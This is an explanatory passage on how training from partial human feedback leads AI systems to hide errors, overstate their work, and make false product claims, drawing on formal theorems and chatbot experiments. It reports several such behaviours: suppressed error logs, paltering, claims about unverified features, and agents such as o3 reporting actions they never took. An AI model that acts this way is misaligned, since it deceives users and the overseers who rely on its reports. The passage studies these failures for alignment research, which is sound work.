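The result depends on how suspicious the rater is. Ordinary logging and hiding differ only when the installation fails, so the chance of success drops out of the comparison. After a failure, ordinary logging leaves an error message worth −4. Hiding leaves a log without one, and at suspicion s that log has an apparent return of

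s × (−4 − r) + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 − s × (5 + r)

This is greater than −4 when

s < 5 / (5 + r)

For r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that such a log conceals a failure still rewards hiding, because an error message would make the failure certain. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, to 50% at r = 5 and 25% at r = 15. But the penalty has no effect if the rater never suspects hiding, however much they would dislike it.

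### When suspicion is the problem

Above the threshold, training selects ordinary logging, which might suggest simply telling raters to be more suspicious. That advice fails when the installation is unlikely to work. With a success chance of 10%, the values are:

| Plan | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
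| Attempt CUDA with ordinary logging | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

The system should stop, but training favours hiding failures when the rater is 50% suspicious, and an open attempt that fails nine times out of ten when the rater is 90% suspicious. If the system stops, the log mentions only the drivers, and the highly suspicious rater assumes it hid a failure. Even a visible failure scores better than that, so training favours the open attempt, although it lowers true value by 3.5 compared with stopping.

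However suspicious the raters are, training here wrongly favors hiding over stopping. Stopping always leaves a log with no entry about CUDA. Hiding leaves such a log only after a failure and otherwise shows a success, so it always looks better than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, the range where stopping is best.

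In a second example, the unseen event is a success. The system has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Ordinary logging records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A "verbose" setting records successes too, but produces a long log that the rater dislikes, at a cost of 1. Measured against stopping, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1. Let trust be the probability the rater gives to a successful installation when the log does not mention NumPy. With a success chance of 50%, the values are:

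| Plan | True value | Apparent value at 90% trust | Apparent value at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with ordinary logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A rater who trusts that silence means success credits the system with an installation that never took place, so training favours stopping. A distrustful rater gives credit only for visible successes, so training favours the long log, even though the rater does not want to read it. Training switches from favouring the long log to favouring stopping when trust reaches 30%. It never favours ordinary logging, the best plan, because stopping is always silent, whereas ordinary logging is silent only when the installation succeeds.

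### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for a trajectory:

overestimation error = G_obs − G if this is positive, and otherwise 0

underestimation error = G − G_obs if this is positive, and otherwise 0

A policy's average errors are the averages over the trajectories it produces. The two failures compare a policy with a reference policy, which in the theorem is a truly best one:

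- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

The second name, overjustification, comes from psychology, where it describes people losing their inner motivation for a task once they start to receive outside rewards for it. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan the next step. The adviser learns more about the student's efforts, but the project suffers.

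Scott Emmons, who helped develop the definitions, used housework to explain both failures in Filan's podcast interview with him, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play might sweep dirt under the furniture, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child might show overjustification by repeatedly taking a longer route through the living room so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see the broom.

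The theorem applies when observations are deterministic. If one policy has the highest possible average apparent return but not the highest true return, and another has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof is short. A rater either overestimates a trajectory or underestimates it, never both, so G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

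average apparent return − average true return = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

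The same equation accounts for the numbers in the examples. The gain in apparent value plus the loss in true value always equals the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation:

| Change from the truly best plan | Gain in apparent value | Loss in true value | Rise in overestimation | Fall in underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log CUDA errors → hide them (50% success, 50% suspicion) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
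| Stop → attempt CUDA openly (10% success, 90% suspicion) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Install NumPy → stop (50% success, 90% trust) | 2.75 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

The first change is deceptive inflation, the second is overjustification, and the third is both at once.

Because the theorem follows from adding up errors, it cannot show how often limited observation leads to a worse policy or how large the loss is, but it does show that any such loss must appear in the raters' errors. A developer who can reveal full trajectories for a random sample of episodes could check for this. The proof applies to any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse, so it covers partly trained policies as well as fully optimised ones.

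### Luck, and outcomes that look alike

A system can also affect what raters believe about events it did not cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, each episode starts in a random state, and the rater cannot tell two of the starting states apart. Suppose one is bad, worth −10, and the other is good, worth 1. From the bad state, the system can go straight to the finish or pass through the good state first, which adds 0.9 (the reward of 1, discounted because it comes later). But only an episode that started in the bad state can spend two steps in these two states, so the detour reveals the bad start to the rater.

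The detour is worth −9.1, and the rater can see that. Going straight to the finish is worth −10, but it looks the same as an episode that started well, so a rater who considers the two equally likely values it at −4.5. Training therefore favours going straight, which gives up 0.9 but conceals the bad luck. If the signs are reversed, so that the lucky start is worth 10 and the detour lowers the return by 0.9, training favours taking the detour because it shows the good luck.

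Overjustification can occur without any effort to inform the rater. Suppose an excellent outcome worth 10 looks exactly like a disaster worth −100, while a good outcome worth 6 looks like a fair one worth 4. A rater who thinks the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely values either outcome in the first pair at −45 and either outcome in the second at 5. Suppose also that aiming for the fair outcome occasionally leads to the disaster. Training then favours the good outcome, which the rater underestimates by 1, over the excellent one, which the rater would have underestimated by 55. This meets the definition of overjustification, although the system has only avoided an option that is easy to mistake for a disaster.

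Conversely, a policy can look better than it is and still be the best available. Suppose that outcomes worth 10 and 6 look alike to the rater, and so do outcomes worth 2 and 0. Trying for the 10 yields 0 half the time, so it averages 5, and the best policy is to take a certain 6. Training selects that policy too, because it never produces the worse-looking observation, even though the rater values it at 8, which is 2 too high. If an audit finds that raters overestimate a system's work, the developer still needs to know what the alternatives were worth to tell whether training chose the wrong policy.

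### How far the result reaches

The theorem depends on the rater not knowing the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the environment, every policy's average apparent return would equal its average true return, though the rater could still misjudge single episodes. A rater who knew that the system always hides errors would treat a log with no CUDA entry as a failure worth −5, and the apparent value of hiding would fall from 4.5 to its true 3.0. A rater who knew that the system always stops would value the same log at 1.

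Real raters cannot know the policy this well, and it changes throughout training, but they might learn from patterns. For example, a rater who knew that half of all CUDA installations fail might notice that no log ever contained an error. Their suspicion could then rise above 83%, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the policy. Lang and colleagues' model excludes this kind of learning because it keeps the belief attached to each observation fixed.

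Changing how raters choose would not solve the problem in general. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three actions in which no rule for answering comparisons leads to the best policy, because raters cannot tell two of the actions apart. Suppose that A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 5, but an attempt at C results in A 10% of the time. C is still the best choice, with an average of 4.5. If B and C look the same to raters, training must give them the same score. If that score is higher than A's, training favors B, because B always gets the higher score and an attempt at C gets it only 90% of the time. If it is lower, training favors A, and if it is equal, all three choices tie.

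Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intention. Lang and colleagues' definition does not require it. They build on earlier work that treats deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Emmons told Filan that his group had deliberately ignored what happens inside the system. Under their definition, behaviour learned by trial and error can count as deceptive if it worsens people's beliefs and earns a better rating.

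Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive under this definition depends on how badly the human reasons. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door, from which its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the house. He replied that the definition best matches ordinary usage when an optimisation process has selected the behaviour. Training would reinforce opening the door if doing so earned approval.

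Filan also asked about the reference policy. The truly best policy might happen to explain a lot to the human, and a trained policy that explained less could then count as deceptive. Emmons said that the group considered letting people choose their own reference policy but decided against it because the choice can change the definition's meaning so much. "Deceptive inflation" is therefore best read as describing an effect on raters relative to a particular alternative policy. The term doesn't specify whether the system represents what raters believe. Whether it does would matter in practice, because restoring error messages to the log removes the reward for hiding them, but a system that could predict raters' beliefs might find other gaps in what they see.

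Overjustification is also sometimes welcome. Filan suggested that someone worried about an AI system's mistakes, or planning its successor, might gladly accept a somewhat lower return to stay well informed. In the NumPy example, verbose logging lowers the true value by 0.5 compared with ordinary logging. If a reliable record of each installation were worth more than 0.5 to the developer, verbose logging would be the better plan. It counts as a failure in the example only because the return does not include that benefit. The case for the hopeless CUDA installation is weaker, since it lowers the true value by 3.5 and the rater learns little from it except that the system was not hiding a failed attempt.

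Lang and colleagues tested the theory in simulated tasks with a handful of states. They fitted reward models to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater and computed the best policy for each reward model. In the CUDA example, behaviour switched from hiding to open logging exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, behaviour matched the prediction except in four settings, where the trained system used verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would stop. These experiments check the algebra, but they cannot show that people form such beliefs or that large models find such strategies. That requires evidence from real systems that make false claims about unseen work.

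Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not calculate an average over every possible trajectory. In a complex task, a rater is more likely to form an impression of a few features, such as whether a program works. They also assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, which excludes systems that write their own reports. For example, an investment assistant might tell its client that the portfolio is growing when it is shrinking. Such a system can influence the rater's belief more directly than one that suppresses an error message.

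Modelling the rater's belief could correct some of the errors that limited observation causes, though not those that concern differences the feedback never reveals.

### When a well-aimed assistant withholds information

A system can hide information even when it has the right goal. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant whose goal is right by construction. An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, and in this version each player may see only part of the world.

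An action is observation interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state of the world could produce the second from the first, but not the first from the second. For example, a full list is more informative than a shortened one because anyone can delete entries from the full list, but nobody can restore them from the short list alone.

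The game can reverse the incentive to hide errors. Suppose an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should skip it and get 0. With logging on, the person runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, because it is rewarded for the real outcome of the person's decision, whereas a system trained on ratings is rewarded for what the rater believes. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that sees nothing hidden from the person never needs to interfere.

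An assistant with private information can sometimes help a person by hiding part of what they would otherwise see. In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions work with the person's other software, but can communicate only by removing entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds 25% of the time. Removing the other three raises this to 100%, even if the person doesn't know the assistant edited the list.

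Each deletion on its own removes information. But if the person knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by whole policies instead of single actions, there is always a best solution without interference. They also prove that the assistant need not interfere with single observations if it can send the person unlimited messages without penalty. In practice, people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the incentive to interfere to persist.

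In a harder case, the assistant shows a person something false to learn what they prefer. The person is choosing between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors (CPUs), but the assistant makes one appear to have graphics processors (GPUs). The person's choice reveals which kind they prefer, and the assistant uses this later when it has to pick a computer for them. Suppose the person loses 5 units of utility from getting the wrong kind of computer and 1 from getting the wrong brand of CPU. The false display loses them at most 1 unit now and avoids a later guess that would lose them 2.5 on average. The assistant's incentive to deceive disappears if the person can state the preference, although Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision would be tiresome.

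They use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, only with more uncertainty. This defence assumes that the person knows the policy, the same demanding assumption made for the rater who cannot be fooled. A person who took the display at face value would wrongly believe that a GPU computer existed, whatever the assistant's goal.

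Human error creates another incentive to withhold information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary states which setting is better, while the full manual also states by how much. With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 then picks it 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person picks correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The average is higher with the summary because the person treats a gap of 1 as if it were 4, and so chooses the worse setting less often.

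The summary's advantage is small and depends on how consistent the person is. At β = 0.1, the same calculation gives 2.39 for the summary and 2.60 for the manual, so the assistant should provide the manual. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, which is plausible, but their calculation assumes that the person understands it perfectly. The result comes entirely from the Boltzmann model's assumption that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake.

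Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, one visible to the person and the other visible only to the assistant, which could hide products but not describe them. When the assistant knew its attribute for two products and the person chose almost at random, hiding four of the five was best, since this left the choice to the assistant. As the person chose more consistently, hiding too many products wasted the person's knowledge of the visible attribute. In a second test, hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information, and it became more useful as the assistant knew more. This was one simple game with no human participants, so the size of these effects elsewhere is unknown.

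These results complicate the search for harmful concealment, because a monitor that flags every missing entry would catch both the hidden error message and the helpful removal of incompatible versions. To tell them apart, a developer has to find out whether the person's decision improved, which requires facts that the person did not see. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants to disclose interference and let users override it. In the CUDA example, the assistant could note that the list omits three incompatible versions and offer to show them, which would preserve the benefit of the filter and let the person check it.

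## What happens to qualities and consequences that raters never see

In the example of the hidden error message, raters guessed at what the log left out, but often they don't consider an unseen quality at all. Someone who compares two versions of an online shop by clicking through them may never think about how securely each one stores passwords. Training for visible features then lowers security, although nobody wants that, because work on security takes time that could have gone into those features. If security were unrelated to anything the rater notices, training would leave it to chance.

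### How competition drives a hidden quality down

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several qualities and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each quality, but the qualities draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its objective as far as these limits allow.

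They prove that if this process settles, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a quality that counts, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose an AI agent maintains the online shop, and raters see its features but not its security. Each unit of one costs a unit of the other, and the two always add up to 10. The shop's true value is

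6 × √features + security

Each extra feature therefore adds less value than the one before, while each unit of security is always worth 1. If security falls below zero, the shop starts leaking customers' data.

| Features | Security | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 |
| 16 | −6 | 18 |
| 25 | −15 | 15 |
| 36 | −26 | 10 |
| 100 | −90 | −30 |

Raters' scores rise at every step. True value rises at first, because the early features add more value than the loss of security removes, and then falls. The final true value depends on how low security can go. With a minimum of −6, training stops at a true value of 18, which is still better than the start. With a minimum of −26, it stops at 10, which is worse than the start.

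A second theorem states when every incomplete objective leads to a bad outcome. The first condition is that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each quality has diminishing returns. The second is that an omitted quality can fall far enough. For any level of value, however low, optimisation will end below that level if the omitted quality's minimum is low enough. If the first condition fails, the machine can pursue some incomplete objective forever while repeatedly returning to an acceptable value.

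Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. In their simulation, the total value eventually fell below where it started, no matter which two of these four the objective included.

The theorems describe what happens if optimisation continues without limit, whereas chatbot developers restrain it with a KL penalty. In the example, a developer who stopped at nine features would get the best possible shop. But raters' scores are still rising at that point, so the developer can't tell from their feedback when to stop.

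The model also assumes that resources are fixed and that every quality competes for them. A more capable system might write better features and more secure code in the same time, so security could improve from one generation to the next even though training keeps it lower than it could have been. Some hidden qualities also support visible ones. Tidy code makes new features easier to add, so raters who reward working features may indirectly reward tidiness.

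### What the remedies require

One remedy is to hold the omitted qualities at their starting levels, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the online shop, this would prevent the harm but also any improvement, because the shop can add features only by reducing security. It would stay at 15 although 19 is possible. The remedy works better when some resources are unused, or when the objective includes several qualities that the machine can trade against each other. It also requires the machine to leave unchanged a large set of qualities that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

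Another remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. They define a quality's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity = (increase in value per unit of the quality) / (increase in resource use per unit of the quality)

At the start, features have a sensitivity of 3 and security 1. An objective based on the most sensitive qualities guarantees improvement for a while, as long as the machine does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The sensitivity of features falls as their number grows, and reaches 1 at nine features. The person then switches the machine off, with the shop at its best value of 19. If the machine could waste resources, it might destroy a lot of security for a tiny gain in features, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

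Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. In each round, the objective includes only the most sensitive and least sensitive qualities, and the machine holds all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, but it requires the demanding assumptions of both methods.

Revising the objective is difficult to apply to preference-based training because the person in the model observes the whole state before each revision. Someone has to know that security has fallen to 1 to stop there, and raters who see only features do not know that. Specialists could supply this information by inspecting the code occasionally, without rating every output, provided they thought to check security.

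### Workers paid only for what can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Piece rates, which pay factory workers for each item they produce, create a similar problem. Workers may raise volume at the expense of quality, or neglect the machines if the employer can guarantee quality some other way.

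In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The best contract can then be a fixed wage, even when employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable task should be. Employers can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another.

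*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, because both have to translate what they intend into something they can implement, and can do so only to a limited extent. In preference-based training, the nearest equivalent of a weak incentive is a low optimisation strength, η. The equivalence is imperfect, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about students' curiosity, whereas a lightly trained policy mostly keeps the habits of its starting policy, good or bad.

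### Consequences that arrive after the rating

Raters also miss consequences that have not happened yet. A customer who rates a chatbot's shopping advice at the end of the conversation does not know whether the television will have the promised features. The rating therefore includes a prediction, which the chatbot's claims influence. If a feature is missing, an accurate answer cannot reassure the customer, so a customer who rewards reassurance may rate a false answer higher.

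Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared feedback given before customers learned the outcome with feedback given afterwards. They built three tasks in which a chatbot advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each case offered three options, each with eight features, and the customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot had the product data, but the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else.

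A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbot, chose an option or none, and compared its experience with that at another store. In one version it gave this feedback straight after the conversation. In the other, it first learned whether the chosen option met the requirement. The researchers scored the true value of each decision as follows:

- A customer who chose nothing got 0.
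- A customer whose choice failed the requirement got −1.
- A customer whose choice met the requirement got the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

The table shows results on the shopping task for Llama 2 7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The researchers trained the model both by DPO and by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

| Training method | Timing of feedback | Average rating | True value |
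|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Because no decision scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They still gave the chatbot nearly perfect ratings. During training on immediate feedback, ratings rose while true value fell, and the same happened in the other two tasks.

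The harm also extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback. After training on feedback given in hindsight, its accuracy was 58%.

### Why hindsight helps, and where it stops helping

With immediate feedback, the reward depends on what the customer expects, so the chatbot can raise it by raising expectations. Hindsight feedback bases the reward partly on an outcome that the chatbot's claims cannot change. Liang and colleagues simulated this outcome instead of using real purchases, which works if the simulator does not treat the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. Even an inaccurate simulator of this kind does not reward exaggeration, because exaggeration does not affect its errors. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, reinforcement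 learning still produced a positive true value of 0.12.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people recruited online. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot questions and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

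| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor training signal here. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, although one led to much worse decisions. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of their decisions.

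The participants judged finished chatbots, however, and none of their feedback went into training. The evidence that simulated customers resemble real ones comes from a separate check of ten scenarios, in which the language model always preferred the same store as most of the 30 participants. Shoppers in the experiment also risked no money and could not verify a claim before buying. Real customers can often read a product page, so the experiment probably represents advice that is unusually hard to check.

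Hindsight also doesn't show what would have happened with another choice. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot, trained with hindsight, told the customer that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust, so had no reason to complain. The true value of this purchase was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer never learned that a suitable model cost $180 less.

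Late consequences create a further gap. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees outcomes for N steps after the interaction, the comparison between two policies can still be wrong by up to

γ^(N + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each step counts less than the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible error is 9 at N = 0 and 3.1 after 10 steps. It takes 43 steps to bring it below 0.1. A simulated purchase can reveal a missing feature at once, but advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to go wrong, and a simulator would have to predict those years well enough to be informative.

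### Claims about features that customers cannot check

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), most of the same researchers later examined what their chatbots had learned to claim. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers created 3,600 shopping scenarios by varying whether the chatbot's data on the cheapest product listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or did not specify it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training on immediate feedback.

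| Feature in the chatbot's data | Claimed as present before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the chatbot's claims much less informative. The three conditions were equally common, so the chatbot's data supported 73% of its positive claims before training but only 39% afterwards. A chatbot that claimed every feature for every product would have reached 33%.

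The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had lost track of the facts. They put the question about the feature to the model in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave to each answer as an estimate of its belief. They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and claim|

The index is 0 if claims depend closely on beliefs and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because claims that always reverse beliefs still depend on them. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that training mostly did not confuse the model about the truth, but made its claims depend on it less. This conclusion is less certain than the change in the claims, because multiple-choice probabilities are an indirect measure of belief.

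After training, the chatbot also did more paltering, the researchers' term for giving a misleading impression through true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. A rater who checked each statement separately would find nothing false in such an answer. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the value of customers' decisions before training and 0.89 afterwards, while the loss associated with unverified claims barely changed. These figures rely on a language model to identify paltering and other misleading language, and people asked to make such judgements agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

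The study compares the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that the training caused the change. But its chatbots came from the earlier experiment, which used simulated feedback, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

### Reports of work that did not happen

Both problems arise when an AI agent reports on its own work. The user does not see the agent's steps, and a false report may have no visible effect until an untested program fails. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, the research group Transluce found that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, reported actions it had not taken while trying to solve tasks. Because this finding concerns a finished model, it does not establish which part of the training, if any, produced the behaviour.

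Feedback from raters is one candidate. "I ran the tests and they passed" reads better than "I could not run the tests", and a rater who sees only the message cannot tell whether it is true. Rewarding the first message would be a case of deceptive inflation. But there are other explanations:

- Interconnects suggests that training may have rewarded o3 for successful calls to software tools, and sometimes counted a fake call as a success. In that case the fault would lie in an automatic check, and no rater need have been involved.
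- The reward may have depended only on whether the task was finished. Interconnects argues that the newer kind of over-optimisation leaves results intact and makes models worse at explaining themselves. The accuracy of the explanation would then be an omitted quality.
- The model may be imitating its training text, in which people who describe solving a problem often mention running code or checking a result.
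- If the system no longer has a record of its earlier steps when a user asks about them, it may produce a plausible guess.

The direction of the errors is partial evidence of whether raters rewarded impressive reports. If the reports had no effect on training, the errors should go both ways, and the system should sometimes fail to mention tests it ran. If raters rewarded impressive reports, most of the errors should flatter the system. Imitation could also produce flattering errors, because people write more about checks they made than about checks they skipped. To separate the effect of imitation from that of feedback, a developer would have to compare the model before and after preference training, as the shopping study did.

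Newer models still falsely report success, at least on impossible coding tasks, where Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 29% for GPT-5.5. If the same rate applied to ordinary failures, an agent that failed at 5% of its tasks would be wrong in 1.5% of its claims of success, and one that failed at half of its tasks would be wrong in 22%. A user who gave the agent harder work would therefore have more reason to doubt its claims of success, even if it misreported failures at the same rate.

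## Whether the learner can correct for raters' errors

If a developer knows how raters misjudge what they see, training can in principle correct for their errors. The raters who approved of the hovering robot hand thought they were watching a grasp. A learner given this information could count their approval as evidence in favour of grasping. Finding out what raters believed is difficult, however, because their feedback records only what they chose.

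### Why choices alone do not reveal errors

Suppose that raters prefer the hover to a visible miss in 88% of comparisons, which at β = 1 corresponds to a gap of 2. Several explanations fit this figure equally well:

| What raters value | How they choose | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| A grasp, worth 2 more than a miss | They mistake the hover for a grasp | Grasp the ball |
| A hover, worth 2 more than a miss | They see correctly and tend to pick what they value | Hover |
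| A miss, worth 2 more than a hover | They see correctly but tend to pick what they like less | Miss the ball |
| Neither | They usually pick hovers out of habit | Anything |

More comparisons of this kind would not help, because all four explanations predict the same choices. The last three are degenerate, meaning that explanations like them can fit any behaviour. People might value exactly what they choose, value the opposite and choose backwards, or value nothing and follow a fixed rule.

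In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a rater's choices is not enough to separate the rater's values from their errors. A full account of the values and errors also predicts the choices, so the shortest description of the choices alone is at most a small fixed amount longer than that account. Adding one line, such as "the rater values whatever this rule selects", turns that description into a degenerate explanation. Degenerate explanations are therefore always among the simplest, while the true account may be longer because it has to describe the values and the errors separately. Simplicity also can't distinguish the rater from one with the opposite values and the opposite way of choosing, since reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the explanation.

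Lang and colleagues cite this result to support the point that a learner can't work out both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. One such assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which raters tend to pick what they think is better. This rules out the last two rows of the table, but it doesn't let the learner distinguish raters who want a grasp from raters who want a hover.

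Other evidence could do that. A developer could show raters the same clips from the side, and if they then rejected the hover, they presumably wanted a grasp all along. Or the developer could ask raters what they think happened in each clip. These methods also require assumptions, the first that a new camera angle changes what raters believe but not what they value, and the second that raters can report their beliefs accurately. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the developer can't confirm them from the original choices.

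### What stays hidden when the belief is known

Lang and colleagues asked how much a learner could recover about the true return function in the best case, with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what raters believe and how they choose. The learner can then use the raters' choices to infer the apparent return of every observation, up to a constant. It still has to infer the true returns from the apparent ones, and more than one return function may fit. The ambiguity is the set of differences between return functions that the learner can never detect from this feedback.

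In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system used the command that suppresses error messages. Both kinds of success are worth 11. If a rater who sees such a log thinks the two kinds equally likely, the feedback establishes only that their average return is 11. The rater would make the same choices if a success were worth 21 with the command and 1 without it.

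The best behaviour differs between these two return functions. If the installation succeeds half the time, the true values are 3.5 for ordinary logging and 3.0 for hiding errors. Under the alternative, ordinary logging is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5, and hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8. A learner with a perfect model of the rater's belief could therefore still train the system to hide errors.

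The general result uses a little linear algebra. Write the rater's belief as a table, B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability that the rater gives to that trajectory on seeing that observation. Multiplying the entries in a row by the trajectories' returns and adding them up gives the observation's apparent return, so

apparent returns = B × G

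The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to G that do not affect any apparent return. In the CUDA example, adding 10 to one kind of success and subtracting 10 from the other is in ker B, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

Not every change in the kernel is possible, however. Lang and colleagues assume that a trajectory's return is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Let Γ be the rule that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories, and im Γ the set of all return functions that it can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that

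ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

where ∩ means that a change has to belong to both sets. Two return functions fit the same feedback exactly when they differ by a member of this set plus a constant. If raters see everything, B changes nothing, its kernel contains only zero, and the ambiguity disappears.

### How visible episodes can settle hidden ones

In the NumPy example, too, the rater can't tell whether the system stopped after installing Python or went on to install NumPy successfully without leaving a message. Lang and colleagues show that the ambiguity is nevertheless zero, because the learner can infer the values of both trajectories from other episodes.

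Suppose that installing Python is worth 1 and a failed attempt at NumPy costs 1. The rater can identify three other episodes with certainty:

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 0 |
| The system tries to install NumPy without Python and fails | −1 |
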